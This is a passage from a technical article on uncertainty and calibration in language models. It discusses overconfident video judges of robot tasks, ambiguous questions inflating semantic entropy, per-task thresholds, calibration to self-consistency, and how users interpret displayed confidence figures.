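Both models were extremely confident. On the task of moving one object near another, Gemini's average confidence was 0.9999, but its precision and recall imply that it judged only 58% of the videos correctly. The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty, measured by entropy, and the size of the error, which combines mistakes about success and quality.

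| Task | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move near | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Pick up | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Put in | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Put on | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Saurabh and colleagues describe Gemini's correlations as consistent, because all four were positive and statistically significant, and GPT's as weaker. The significance is doubtful because the reported *p*-value for Gemini on the pick-up task implies about 3,000 independent observations, but there were only 396 videos. The researchers seem to have counted repeated runs on the same video as separate evidence. If each video counted once, two of GPT's correlations would be clearly different from zero, but only one of Gemini's would be, the one for the put-in task.

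Neither model's uncertainty was therefore a dependable guide on all four tasks. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, because Gemini's correlation was highest on a task where its average confidence rounded to 1.0000. A low rank correlation can also understate a score's usefulness, as it did in the physics simulations, so an error AUROC for each task would have been a more direct test.

### Ambiguity mistaken for error

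Samples can disagree because the question has more than one good answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of asking what it is called when someone mixes up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both reasonable answers. An uncertainty score based on disagreement would be high, so a program that declines uncertain answers might reject a correct one.

In another example, the question is how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer can be 256, the total number, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong. After the researchers took ambiguity into account, the predicted chance of error fell to 0.0%.

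They did this by training a second model to estimate the probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous. One version of the method then combines two error predictors, $E_a$ for ambiguous questions and $E_u$ for unambiguous ones:

$$\hat c=(1-\hat a)\,E_u+\hat a\,E_a$$

The next table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B with three uncertainty scores. The score in the last row is designed to ignore ambiguity. It measures how much the next answer changes when earlier answers are added to the prompt.

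| Score | Dataset | No ambiguity labels | True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | AmbigQA | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 |
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Effect of earlier answers | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Information about which questions are ambiguous improved semantic entropy on both datasets. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say the predicted labels helped more than the true ones because they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no values. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the last row the true labels did not help at all, while the predicted ones nearly tripled the PRR. The ambiguity model probably picked up other information about errors, so the gains in the last column don't all come from recognising ambiguity.

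A model can also be wrong when a question is ambiguous. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-14B answered 50% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 55% of the others, although an ambiguous question has more acceptable answers. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, the model could not get an ambiguous question wrong, however much its samples disagreed, because both answers counted as correct. A program that recognises an ambiguous question could ask the user what she means instead of declining.

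### One threshold for several tasks

A threshold fitted on one task may let through too many errors on another, even if the score ranks answers well on both. For example, when GPT-4.1 judged robots, its average confidence was 0.994 on the put-in task and 0.979 on the move-near task, but its precision and recall imply that its accuracy fell from about 86% to 60%. A threshold lenient enough to accept most of the judgements on the first task would probably accept far too many on the second.

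Calibration solves this problem if it holds on each task separately. Answers with a confidence of 80% are then right 80% of the time on every task, and the threshold $c/(1+c)$ works for all tasks with the same penalty for errors. Calibration over a mixture of tasks is not enough. If answers with a confidence of 80% are right 95% of the time on one task and 65% on another, they may still be calibrated on average. A program meant to accept only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right would accept all of them, including those from the harder task.

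The engineer can instead fit a separate threshold for each task, which takes few labelled questions if the model ranks its answers well. If she has no labelled questions, the method of Zollo and colleagues is a partial substitute. It generates two answers to each practice question and records whether they agree. It then fits a never-decreasing curve that converts an existing score, such as token probability, into the probability of agreement. One pair of answers gives little information about a single question, but the curve pools many pairs. Once the curve is fitted, the model has to answer each new question only once.

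This calibrates the score to self-consistency, not to correctness. If $C$ is the converted confidence, $S$ the self-consistency and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\bigl|E[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|E[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|E[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

With enough practice questions, the method makes the first term on the right small on average. The second term stays large if the model often repeats the same wrong answer, as in the clinical study. Zollo and colleagues report that it substantially improved calibration to correctness on their mathematics and question-answering tasks, where self-consistency and accuracy were closely related.

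### When a person reads "90% sure"

An automatic filter can use "90%" as a label for a group of answers, because the engineer has measured how often answers in that group are wrong. A person who sees the number usually has no such measurements and has to read it as a 90% chance that the answer is right.

Suppose a user loses 1 unit by checking an answer and 8 units by acting on a wrong one. She should check whenever the chance of error is above 12.5%, so she won't check if the program displays "90%". But if only 70% of such answers are correct, relying on them loses her 2.4 units on average, more than twice the loss from checking. A filter using the same losses and the same score would avoid this extra loss because its fitted threshold would be above 90%.

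Another reader might lose only 2 from a wrong answer. She should check only when the chance of error is above 50%, so the difference between 90% and 70% doesn't affect her. A number shown to many people therefore has to be accurate near each person's threshold, while a filter has only one threshold. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a 91% probability of cancer calls for a different action from a 54% probability, even though the most likely diagnosis is the same.

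A person can use uncalibrated scores if she needs only their order, for example to review the least certain answers first. A program can also use a fitted threshold to replace the score with an instruction such as "check this answer". The engineer then has to decide for the reader how serious an error is.

When the program does show a number, the reader also needs to know what the number measures. If the engineer calibrated it to self-consistency, "90%" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. A reader could easily mistake that for a 90% chance that the answer is true.
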